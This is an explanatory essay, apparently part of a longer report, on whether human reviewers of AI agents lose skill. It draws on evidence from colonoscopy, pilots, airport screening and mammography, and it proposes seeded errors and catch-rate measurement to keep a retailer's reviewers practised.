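Priya reviews account closures well because she used to investigate fraud herself. Now the agent investigates and she judges its proposals. In three years she may be worse at judging them, and when she leaves, the retailer may have nobody who has ever built a fraud case by hand.

### How automation removes practice

The classic account of this problem comes from Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*. It concerns people who ran industrial plants as computers took over the controls. The argument goes like this:

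1. Engineers automate the parts of a job that they know how to specify, which tend to be the routine ones. The operator keeps whatever the engineers couldn't automate, and has to watch the machine as well.
2. The routine work was also the operator's practice. Hand skills get worse without use, and people find it harder to recall knowledge that they rarely need.
3. The operator takes over only when something has gone wrong. This takes more skill than normal running, so the hardest work falls to someone who is out of practice.
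4. The operator also has to catch up with events. People who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. In an emergency there is no time for that.
5. As the machine gets more reliable, the operator takes over less often and gets even less practice. The most successful automated systems may therefore need the most investment in training.

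Watching the machine doesn't solve this, because even highly motivated people can't stay alert for rare events for more than about half an hour. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge points out that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". A reviewer who types a reason beside every approval could be just as inattentive.

The problem also gets worse from one generation to the next. The first people to oversee automated plants had previously run them by hand, and Bainbridge worried that the new systems were "riding on their skills". Their successors would have only classroom teaching, which people tend not to understand or remember without practical exercises.

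Reviewing an agent differs from running a plant in ways that help Priya. She can usually leave a closure until the next day, so she has time to catch up on the case. She also judges 20 closures a day, and Bainbridge accepts that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of experience. How much practice Priya gets still depends on how she reviews. She is doing some of her old job if she opens the courier's records and works out what happened, but not if she approves closures from the agent's summary.

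Bainbridge based the argument on studies of operators and general findings about memory, and did not measure how much skill anyone lost. That leaves open how large the loss is, how quickly it happens and whether it matters for someone who reviews an AI system's work.

### Four ways a reviewer can get worse

People often use "deskilling" for several different things. A reviewer's performance could fall for any of these reasons:

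| Effect | What it would look like at the retailer | What might reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Decay of an existing skill | Priya forgets how to read the courier's location data | Practice |
| Failure to acquire a skill | A new reviewer has only ever seen cases that the agent had already worked out | Learning the job from the beginning |
| Loss of awareness of the current situation | Priya still has the skill, but joins a dispute after the agent has taken 40 steps | Time to read the file |
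| Lower effort | Priya has the skill and the file, but skims it because the agent is usually right | Possibly just a good reason to try |

Loss of awareness is part of the "out-of-the-loop" problem, which Endsley and Kiris studied in 1995. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* applies the idea to AI agents. Their users stop doing the work and passively receive information about it, but must still notice when to step in.

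Any of the four effects can produce the same low score when someone works without AI, but a refresher course would do little for Priya if she still knows how to investigate and has stopped bothering. Most experiments on AI and skill can't fully separate these effects, so their results don't prove permanent loss when a milder explanation fits just as well.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence that AI erodes professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the colon to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

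Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged over 27 years' experience. In late 2021, the centres installed software that marks suspected growths on the screen as the doctor works. It came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the same doctors worked with and without it.

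The researchers compared the three months before and the three months after the software arrived. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies under the new arrangement to allow for the time doctors needed to get used to it.

| | Before AI | After AI arrived, software off | After AI arrived, software on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Found at least one adenoma | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 186 (25.3%) |

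The detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), which is unlikely to be due to chance. The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. However, doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before, and slightly more cancers (eight, up from six). Perhaps they were mostly missing less dangerous growths, though these numbers are too small to be sure.

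The study can't show that AI caused the fall. All four centres got the software within three weeks of each other, and the study had no similar group of doctors who carried on without it. Something else that changed that winter could have caused the fall.

The doctors' workload changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that busier doctors may have had less time or been more tired. Budzyń and colleagues couldn't check this because they had no data on how long doctors spent looking.

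Some of the fall may also be regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The two centres with the highest rates before AI had the largest falls. Among the 19 doctors, the rate for the five women fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. So a large part of the overall fall comes from a few doctors whose rates were very high before AI.

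The colonoscopies with the software on give another reason for doubt. The Polish doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of these, compared with 28.4% of colonoscopies before the software arrived. In a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points, so if the doctors had only become worse at working without the software, their rate with it should probably have been higher than 28.4%. The lower rate fits a cause that affected every colonoscopy, such as the heavier workload. It would also fit doctors looking less carefully all the time because they had come to rely on the software.

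Budzyń and colleagues instead conclude from the same numbers that AI may have looked good in earlier trials partly because doctors who use it on some days do worse on days without it, which lowers the comparison group's results.

Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost skill. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks the doctors may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues themselves suggest that doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without AI, which is closer to reduced effort than to lost skill.

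### Later studies of colonoscopy

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The measure was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across:

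| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After losing it, neither group did significantly worse than before they first used it. Among the experienced doctors, three got worse and three got better.

This result is less reassuring than it looks. It is uncertain enough to allow a fall of about five percentage points among the experienced doctors, nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors also gained nothing from AI while they had it, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors were about a year and a half further into the study by the last phase, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase.

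Timing may explain why the two studies disagree. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once the AI is gone. A temporary effect would fit lower effort much better than lost skill.

But a temporary effect could still matter a lot for people who review agents, because the agent stays in use. Priya might investigate less carefully for as long as she works alongside it, even if she would recover after the retailer switched it off.

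There is little other evidence. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, also published in 2026, in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not fall after their hospital introduced it. Over three years, those doctors, too, may have improved for other reasons. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned with AI later did better colonoscopies than those who trained without it, but the study covered only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one.

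### Learning a skill with AI's help

The evidence that AI can stop people from learning something new is stronger, because researchers have tested this effect with random assignment. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 software engineers, mostly junior, to learn Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for writing Python programs that handle several tasks at once. All of them used Python every week, but none knew Trio.

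Each engineer had 35 minutes to write two features. One group had an AI assistant that could produce the correct code on request, while the other group had only the instructions and the web. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. They knew the quiz was coming, but the researchers had encouraged them to work as fast as they could.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. That time difference could be chance.

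Anthropic, where the study took place, thinks the engineers without AI learned more because they made more mistakes and had to fix them. How people used the AI also seemed to matter:

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started alone, then handed everything over | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had AI find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
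| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The people who asked the AI only about concepts scored about as well as those who had no AI, and were nearly as fast as those who handed everything over to it. If that pattern held up, a company could keep most of the speed without losing the learning.

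The groups are far too small to support a firm conclusion. Engineer's Codex, a programming blog, points out that the 86% comes from two people. The engineers also chose how to use the AI, so those who were already better at learning may have been the ones who asked better questions.

The blog also objects that the quiz left out writing code, which is what AI is best at. That is a fair criticism of the study as a test of programming, but it matters less for oversight, because reviewers read code and look for what is wrong with it. The more serious objection is that a quiz straight after a 35-minute task measures what people learned that day. Those who used AI might have caught up by their third or fourth project with Trio.

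Studies of students have found similar effects. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Students with access to GPT-4 scored 48% higher on practice problems than those without it, but 17% lower on a later exam that everyone took without AI. A version of the tutor that gave more structured help did less harm.

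AI can also teach well when the person does the work. In one trial, 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while an AI assessed and coached them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations, a very large gain. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* cautions that these trials assigned people to tools rather than ways of thinking, so they don't directly show why some tools taught more than others.

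This is a problem for a retailer that plans to replace Priya with someone who has only ever reviewed the agent's proposals. Replacing her this way is probably a greater risk than Priya forgetting how to investigate.

### Giving up sooner

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested what happens just after people lose access to AI. They ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. In each, one group worked through problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, which could give them the answers immediately. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People could skip any problem.

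| Experiment | People analysed | Solved without AI: AI group and comparison group | Skipped: AI group and comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% and 74% | 20% and 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% and 77% | 10% and 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% and 89% | 8% and 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass that test by copying the AI's answers. In the second experiment, they fixed this by testing everyone before the AI appeared. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the gap in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

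Part of the gap probably comes from practice, since the comparison group had just worked through the earlier problems themselves, and the rest may be lower effort. None of it is skill decay, because ten minutes with a chatbot can't make anyone forget how to do fractions. Effort may have dropped because, as Liu and colleagues suggest, people find the work more tiring to do alone after getting answers in seconds. The participants also had little reason to persist, because they earned the same whether or not their answers were right, while a professional reviewer has more at stake.

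In the second experiment, people who said they mainly used the AI to get answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who used it for hints solved 76%. Those who ignored the AI solved 89%, well above the 77% in the comparison group, who never had it. Ignoring the AI wouldn't have made them better at fractions, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. The results don't show that asking for hints protects people, because those who asked for hints may also have been more able or motivated than those who asked for answers, even though all these groups had done about equally well on the earlier test.

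Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts an hour or builds up over months of daily use. If it lasts even an hour, a reviewer who has just approved thirty easy cases may give up too soon on a hard one.

### Pilots, and how fast unused skills fade

Airline pilots have supervised automation for decades, so evidence from them covers a much longer period. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation switched on.

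*Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that the pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They did worse at the thinking that automation normally does for them, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of where the aircraft is takes "flat-out intellectual work", and that the worrying problems appeared there.

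Navigating without a map is also harder than following one, so even pilots in full practice might have made some of these mistakes, and 16 pilots is a small group. But the result fits what researchers have found about skills in general.

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles on how well people kept a skill they had stopped using. There was almost no loss immediately after training. After more than a year without practice, average performance had fallen by 1.4 standard deviations, so a typical person did about as well as someone in the bottom tenth had done at the end of training. People lost less skill at physical tasks than at mental ones, and less at tasks that depend on speed than at those that depend on accuracy.

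That is discouraging for reviewers, whose work is almost entirely mental and depends on accuracy. However, these figures are a poor guide to how fast Priya will decline, because they describe people who stopped using a skill altogether, while she still looks at cases every day. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a much larger review with 1,344 results, notes that earlier reviews drew on a modest number of studies, most of which followed people for only a short time. But it covers skills with a physical component, so it doesn't provide a better figure for office work.

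Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a closer match, a group of accountants who had used an automated system continuously for more than a decade. Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found that when the company took the system away, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The system wasn't AI, and this was a single workplace, but the case shows that professionals can forget ordinary parts of their job without leaving it.

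### What Anthropic's engineers worry about

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them about working with Claude. The resulting report (Anthropic, 2025) describes a "paradox of supervision": using Claude well requires supervising it, which takes the coding skills that heavy use may erode. One engineer worried more about losing the ability to use AI safely than about losing the ability to program without it.

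Several engineers described how the loss might happen. Someone who tracks down a difficult bug by hand reads a lot of unrelated code and documentation, and learns how the whole system works along the way. When Claude goes straight to the bug, they miss that learning. One engineer who used to explore every setting of a new tool now had to ask AI about things they could once have recalled instantly in conversation.

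Experience also affected which problems people could notice. A security engineer remembered Claude proposing something "really smart in the dangerous way", like a talented junior's idea. Only someone with enough experience would have seen the problem. A senior engineer said they usually knew what the right answer should look like because they had learned to program the hard way, and that they would worry more if they were starting out now. Some senior staff also said that juniors asked them questions less often, which also gives juniors fewer chances to learn.

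Others weren't worried. One admitted to losing programming skills but expected them to come back if needed. Another had lost only minor skills, such as making charts, and could still write critical code well. A third questioned the idea of "getting rusty", because it assumes programming will one day go back to how it was.

These are opinions, and they may be wrong in either direction. The interviewees were the first 53 people to respond, none of the answers were anonymous, and everyone worked for the company that makes Claude. The survey is also old for this technology. At the time, more than half of the respondents said they could fully hand over at most a fifth of their work, so they were still getting a lot of practice.

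This concern is common in other professions too. Scientific American cites a 2026 survey in which 77% of American physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying on AI too much. These figures don't measure how many have actually lost skills.

### Reasons to worry less

The simplest reply is that people working with AI can get better results than before, even if they do worse on their own. Suppose the retailer's agent halves its rate of wrongful closures, while Priya's catch rate falls from 80% to 60%. The same number of wrongful closures would get through as before. If her catch rate fell by less, customers would be better off.

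This is a good argument for using AI in general, but it is less convincing for oversight. It holds only if the agent also makes fewer of the most harmful mistakes. If it stops making minor mistakes but still occasionally locks out a care home, the remaining cases are the ones where Priya's judgement matters most. The retailer would also need someone to do the work if the agent failed for a week.

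Another reply is that it's fine to let some skills lapse. Most programmers no longer manage a computer's memory by hand, and one of Anthropic's engineers was glad to have learned such skills but didn't miss using them. Similarly, the retailer shouldn't pay Priya to keep practising with the old refund form. A skill is worth keeping if she would use it to tell a sound action from a harmful one, such as recognising a courier's mistake in the delivery records.

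That rule is sensible but hard to apply, because people don't always know where their judgement comes from. If the refund form made Priya read every customer's address, filling it in may have taught her what a care home's orders look like, even if the task is otherwise pointless.

Reviewing may also teach a skill of its own. Priya sees the agent's proposals all day and may come to know its typical mistakes better than any fraud investigator would. The programmers who caught more silent defects after seeing their earlier results may be an example of this. But Bainbridge argues that operators build useful knowledge only by using it and finding out whether it worked. Priya rarely finds out whether the closures she approves were correct, so she could review for years and learn very little about what she misses.

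Finally, people may adapt. The Norwegian doctors did about as well after losing AI as before they had it, and someone who once knew a job can probably relearn it faster than a beginner can learn it. But relearning takes time, so it doesn't help when a decision is due the same day. This reply is also much weaker for Priya's successor than for Priya, because the successor never learned the job and has no skill to recover.

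### The missing measurement

The worry about oversight rests on the claims that people who hand work to AI become less able to do it themselves, and that people who are less able to do the work catch fewer of the AI's mistakes. Few studies have measured whether the same people both lose skill and catch fewer mistakes.

The experiments on learning support the first claim for beginners, but the evidence on experienced professionals is mixed. The finding that better programmers fixed more silent defects in an agent's code gives some support to the second claim. But those programmers differed in many ways, and nobody had reduced the weaker ones' skill by giving them AI. A person who loses some skill might still be more skilled than someone who never had it.

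Most studies in this area don't measure how well people catch an AI's mistakes while supervising it. The Polish researchers counted the growths that doctors found without AI. Shen and Tamkin came closer by testing whether engineers could find errors in code, but they used a quiz rather than having the engineers supervise an agent.

Researchers could test for this loss of skill directly by randomly assigning people who already know a job to two groups. For six months, one group would only review an agent's work, while the other would also do some of the work by hand. Researchers would then give both groups the same cases, including known agent errors, and compare the share of errors each group catches. They should also offer some reviewers a reward for each error they catch. If the reward closed the gap between the groups, the cause was probably lower effort rather than lost skill.

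Such a study would need about 390 agent errors judged in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 50%. If each reviewer judged 20 errors, each group would need about 20 reviewers, and probably more, because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. The retailer couldn't do this with Priya alone, but a bank or hospital group with a hundred reviewers could.

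## Keeping reviewers practised and measuring what they catch

The retailer can list the skills it needs, give Priya regular practice in them and test whether she still catches mistakes. It can't wait for a bank to run a six-month experiment first. These steps make sense even if AI turns out not to erode skill, because a low catch rate is a problem whatever caused it.

### Which skills to keep

A skill is worth keeping if someone needs it to recognise the agent's errors, to take over when the agent fails, or to train the next reviewer.

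To find the skills that expose errors, the retailer can go through last year's wrongful closures and write down which fact revealed each mistake. If the courier's location data revealed five of the twelve mistakes and the old refund form revealed none, Priya should keep practising with the location data and can probably forget the form. The list will leave out mistakes that nobody noticed, so an experienced investigator should add to it.

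Taking over from the agent requires enough people as well as practice. If the agent fails for a week, most of the 20 closures a day can wait, but customers will expect their refunds. Handling 970 refunds a day at six minutes each would take 97 hours, or about 12 people, so two reviewers could not do it however well practised they were. The retailer needs a fallback rule, such as automatically paying any refund under $50 where the courier's record shows a lost parcel, and enough people to handle the rest.

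Training a successor requires someone who can build a fraud case from scratch and explain each step, and it takes time. In an abstract for the *British Society of Breast Radiology Annual Scientific Meeting 2016*, Yan Chen compared 59 new readers of screening mammograms with 726 more experienced readers on the same difficult cases. The new readers found 72% of the cancers, while the more experienced readers found 86%.

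### Ways to practise

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi) gives the fullest list of measures for people who oversee agents. Those meant to preserve skill include exercises without AI, regular retraining, and rotation between tasks or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. The position paper draws mostly on research from other fields, and its measures are largely untested on people who oversee agents.

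Unassisted practice means doing the underlying task without AI to keep the skill. Priya could take a suspicious account, investigate it from the original records and write down her decision before seeing the agent's. This might take 45 minutes instead of ten, but it settles a real case. The retailer should pick the cases at random, or she may practise only on the easy ones. If she and the agent disagree, a colleague should check the records, since either could be wrong.

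Rotation needs at least two people. One can work some cases by hand while the other reviews more of the agent's proposals, and then they swap. This also gives each of them a rest from approving proposals.

Few companies do much of this. The consultancy BCG surveyed 70 senior executives, and half said they already saw employees losing skills to AI. Only one company in ten had an organisation-wide strategy or targeted initiatives, and a third hadn't explicitly discussed the problem. BCG describes an Indian bank that holds an AI-free session on the first Friday of each month, with case studies and design assignments. At Shell, junior staff must frame a problem and produce a first analysis before they use AI to refine it. BCG reports good early results at Shell but gives no measurements, so these examples are useful but don't show that the practice works.

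Some errors are too rare for reviewers to get practice through ordinary work. The retailer could invent a case in which a thief takes over an old account, changes the address and claims for parcels that the real customer received. It could also rehearse a day without the agent. BCG describes companies that run "AI failure drills", putting made-up facts and unexpected answers into training exercises to see how employees respond.

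Airlines combine routine practice with simulated emergencies. Under US rules, an airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. Since March 2019, US airlines have also had to train pilots in a simulator to fly by hand at low speed and with unreliable airspeed readings. Hand flying on everyday flights is mostly recommended rather than required. In January 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to have pilots fly by hand when the workload is low, after an analysis of flight data found an increase in handling errors. The increase is good evidence of a problem, but it doesn't show that more hand flying solves it.

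Counting landings may also protect the wrong skill. The pilots Casner and colleagues tested struggled more with navigation than with hand flying, and three landings every 90 days would do little to improve their navigation. So Priya's practice should include working out what happened to a parcel as well as filling in the closure form by hand.

Reviewing past mistakes is another form of practice that takes little effort. *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, a study of missed cancers, lists it among the suggested ways to improve breast screening. Such review may also have helped the programmers who fixed more silent defects in their second round. But a mistake looks obvious to anyone who already knows the answer, so the retailer should mix old mistakes with old sound decisions, ask reviewers to judge them all, and only then reveal which were wrong.

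### Fake threats in airport X-rays

A seeded error is a known fault that someone places in the review queue to see whether the reviewer catches it. Many airports do this all day with threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. When screeners suspect a threat, they press a button and immediately learn whether the software had added one.

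*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that the fake threats make targets less rare, give screeners feedback and measure how many threats they spot. At many airports, under European Union rules, screeners who spot too few must do extra training and pass a test before they return to work.

Screeners at the airport they studied spotted 88% of the fake threats, but some fakes were easy to recognise. The researchers had 51 professional screeners rate 600 of the images, with at least 12 rating each one. The screeners judged 34% to be unrealistic. Some threats lay at an odd angle or seemed to pass through other objects, while others were in places no terrorist would choose, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Screeners judged 65% of the images unrealistic when the threat was among loose items in a tray, but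 only 8% when it was in a bag.

Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the 88% probably overstates how many real threats screeners would spot. It is unclear by how much. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a report in which baggage screeners missed as many as 95% of their targets. That report covered different airports and a different kind of test, so the figures aren't comparable, but it shows how misleading a good score on planted threats could be.

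The scores are more useful for comparing screeners, because those who spot more fake threats also do better in certification tests. Even this comparison takes a lot of data. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling many results for each person and using a large library of threats that represent what screeners need to find.

Airport security requirements also vary widely in how much evidence supports them. International rules require regular computer-based training, and *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* cites several studies showing that screeners need it to keep their detection rates high. The European Union also limits screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray images at a time. According to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, little is known about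 how performance changes over time, so there is no good evidence that 20 minutes is the right limit. The EU rule is therefore a weak basis for setting the same limit for people who review agents.

### How planted errors change people's judgement

Planting errors can also change how people review, because it makes errors less rare. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to stop people missing rare targets, including having two people search together and forcing them to slow down. The only one that worked was adding ten blocks of 40 images to a set of 1,000 in which 2% had targets. In the added blocks, half the images had targets and people learned whether they were right. People then missed no more of the rare targets than of the common ones, but they raised more false alarms.

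Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested whether adding images with planted targets would work better than having two people read every image. Volunteers searched for a faint letter T, which appeared in 4% of the images. In one arrangement, two people read each image, and a third settled disagreements. In the other, only one person did the first reading and spent the time saved on extra images that always contained a T, which raised the share of images with a target to 44%.

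People found more targets under the new arrangement, but probably raised more false alarms too. They also took longer to decide that nothing was there, 22.8 seconds instead of 13.5. It was less clear whether they got better at telling targets from other images. In a second experiment, with blurred discs that looked more like tumours, hits and false alarms both rose again, and people told targets from other images about equally well under both arrangements. Chen and Howe therefore don't recommend a clinical trial.

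The participants were volunteers looking at artificial images. Chen and Howe also cite two studies, one with specialists who screen for cervical cancer, in which bursts of frequent targets did make people better at telling targets from non-targets. Still, the retailer should expect seeded errors mainly to make its reviewers more willing to refuse, which is a worthwhile tradeoff for account closures but not for $18 refunds.

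The effect also fades within a few dozen images, so planting a large batch of errors once a month wouldn't keep reviewers alert. Spreading the same number over the month is better for measurement too, because it shows how reviewers do on ordinary days.

Feedback can help or hurt depending on what it tells people. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammogram-reading experiment in which exaggerated feedback about misses made people too ready to report a cancer, when the usual problem is that they are too reluctant. In *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of fake-ID checks, feedback after every decision didn't stop people missing rare fakes. Since people who are constantly told they were right learn to expect no problems, the retailer should tell Priya about the mistakes she missed and the sound closures she refused, but needn't confirm each of the hundreds she rightly approved.

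### Test sets for breast-screening readers

Everyone who reads screening mammograms for the National Health Service takes a test called PERFORMS. Each test set has 60 difficult cases with known answers. Biopsies confirmed the cancers, and the normal cases were still normal three years later. Readers judge the cases at their usual workstations, see their mistakes as soon as they finish the set, and later learn how they compare with other readers.

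The test exists because real screening provides too little information about each reader. Only about 8 to 15 women in every 1,000 screened have cancer, and *Look how far we have come* explains that it can take several years of ordinary results to judge one reader. A retailer whose agent gets 2% of closures wrong has a similar problem.

Test scores predict real performance, but weakly. Among 452 readers in England, the correlation between cancer detection in PERFORMS and in real screening was 0.18, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This is partly due to luck, since a reader who screens 4,500 women over three years will find about 35 cancers and could easily have found six more or fewer by chance. The 56 readers with unusually poor results on at least one test found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women in real screening, compared with 7.9 for the other readers. The test is therefore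 a reasonable way to choose who should get extra help, but a poor result is not enough on its own to justify removing someone from the job.

Scores from different years are also hard to compare. Michalopoulou, Pugalenthi and colleagues (2023), in *A comparison of breast screening performance based on a standardised test*, looked at eight yearly sets from 2015 to 2022. Average detection ranged from 85% to 95%, partly because some sets were harder than others. In 2020, when the Covid lockdown had interrupted screening, readers found the most cancers but also wrongly recalled many healthy cases. Michalopoulou and colleagues think the loss of ordinary practice was partly responsible, but the cases also differed that year, so the study can't separate the two explanations.

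There is less evidence that taking the tests makes readers better. In an abstract in *Symposium Mammographicum 2023*, Chen, James and colleagues describe an extra PERFORMS set designed to reduce false alarms. Among 317 readers who took it, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared rose from 83.3% on the ordinary set before it to 88.0% on the ordinary set after it. But the two ordinary sets contained different cases, and there was no comparison group. Average scores on this measure have varied by more than seven points between yearly sets, so the extra training may have done very little.

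Qenam, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection*, instead followed 41 Australian readers in real screening, from two years before their first test set to two years after it. The median detection rate rose from 55.2 to 61.6 cancers per 10,000 cases, which could be chance (p = 0.06). There was no comparison group here either. The 28 readers who improved had started with lower rates than the 13 who got worse, which is what regression to the mean would produce. One of the researchers sits on the board of a company that provides this kind of training.

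Even so, the retailer should build its own small test set. With sixty old cases whose outcomes are known, it could compare Priya with a new colleague on the same decisions, which everyday work doesn't allow. It could also run the agent on those cases. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* describes an AI that read the same 600 PERFORMS cases as human readers. If the agent and the reviewers get the same cases wrong, review adds less protection than you would expect from their separate scores.

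### Measuring the catch rate

Seeded errors in the everyday queue measure what reviewers catch during normal work, including late in the day with cases still to review, whereas a test set measures what they can catch when they know they are being tested.

Suppose the retailer plants 60 wrong closures over three months and its reviewers catch 48. Their catch rate is 80%, but with a sample this small the true rate could be from about 68% to 88% (a 95% confidence interval). If the agent proposes eight wrong closures a month, the reviewers would miss 1 to 2.6 of them on average, costing roughly $5,000 to $13,000 a month.

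The total can also hide a serious weakness. The reviewers might have caught 38 of 40 seeds involving stolen passwords but only 10 of 20 involving shared addresses. The retailer would know from the separate counts that care homes were still at risk and that more training on passwords would be a waste of time.

Seeded errors don't show what the sorter fails to send to a reviewer. Somebody has to check a random sample of unreviewed decisions to find those misses. If 300 randomly chosen refunds contain no errors, the retailer can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%. That still allows nearly ten wrong refunds a day. It also assumes the person checking notices every error. If they notice only 80%, the limit rises to about 1.2%, and if they do as badly as the testers in Anthropic's trial, it rises to about 7%. The checker should therefore get a few seeded errors too.

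The retailer could collect other measures more easily but would learn much less from them. A perfect reviewer and one who refuses one closure in fifty at random can have the same approval rate. Reviewers can also be confident when they have missed an error, as the programmers were with silent defects.

Review time has some value as a warning. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and for reviews that take no longer when the agent's work is more complex. They also propose tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. These patterns may mean that a reviewer has stopped reading, but an experienced reviewer may also have become faster. Reviewers who know they are being timed can also leave a case open without reading it. Review time therefore can't replace the catch rate, but a drop in review time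 is a reason to check it.

### The risks of planting errors

Unlike a fake bomb in an X-ray image, a fake account closure can do real harm, locking out a customer if the reviewer approves it and the software carries it out. Anthropic avoided this in its trial by changing only the text of the prompt. The retailer should use dummy accounts and have the software block any action on them, whatever the reviewer decides. It should test that block before planting anything. Someone also has to keep a list of the seeds and remove them afterwards, or they will end up in the fraud statistics and perhaps in the data used to train the next agent.

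Reviewers may learn to recognise the seeds instead of the errors. If every dummy account is less than a year old, they will look at the account's age first. Copying the details of real mistakes and changing the names should make seeds more convincing. After revealing the seeds, the retailer can ask reviewers whether anything gave those cases away. But even convincing seeds represent only mistakes that someone has thought of, so a good score is weak evidence that reviewers will catch new ones.

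Testing people at work is also a form of surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could reuse the data to judge performance, and that people may start trying to score well instead of doing the job well. For example, a reviewer with a bonus for catching seeds could get it by refusing everything.

The retailer should tell reviewers that it plants errors, but not when. Chen and Howe told their volunteers about the planted targets because a clinic couldn't deceive its radiologists. The retailer should also count false alarms as well as catches, and use individual results only to decide on training and workload. Airports go further and take people off the job until they pass a test, which may be justified when a single miss could bring down an aircraft.

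### A month at the retailer

Suppose Priya shares the reviews with Tom, who joined after the agent took over account closures. In a month of 20 working days, they review 400 closures and 200 large payments. Each review takes ten minutes, so the total is 100 hours, or two and a half hours a day per person. Their supervisor, who used to run fraud investigations, prepares the seeded errors.

| Activity | Amount per month | Extra hours |
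|---|---|---|
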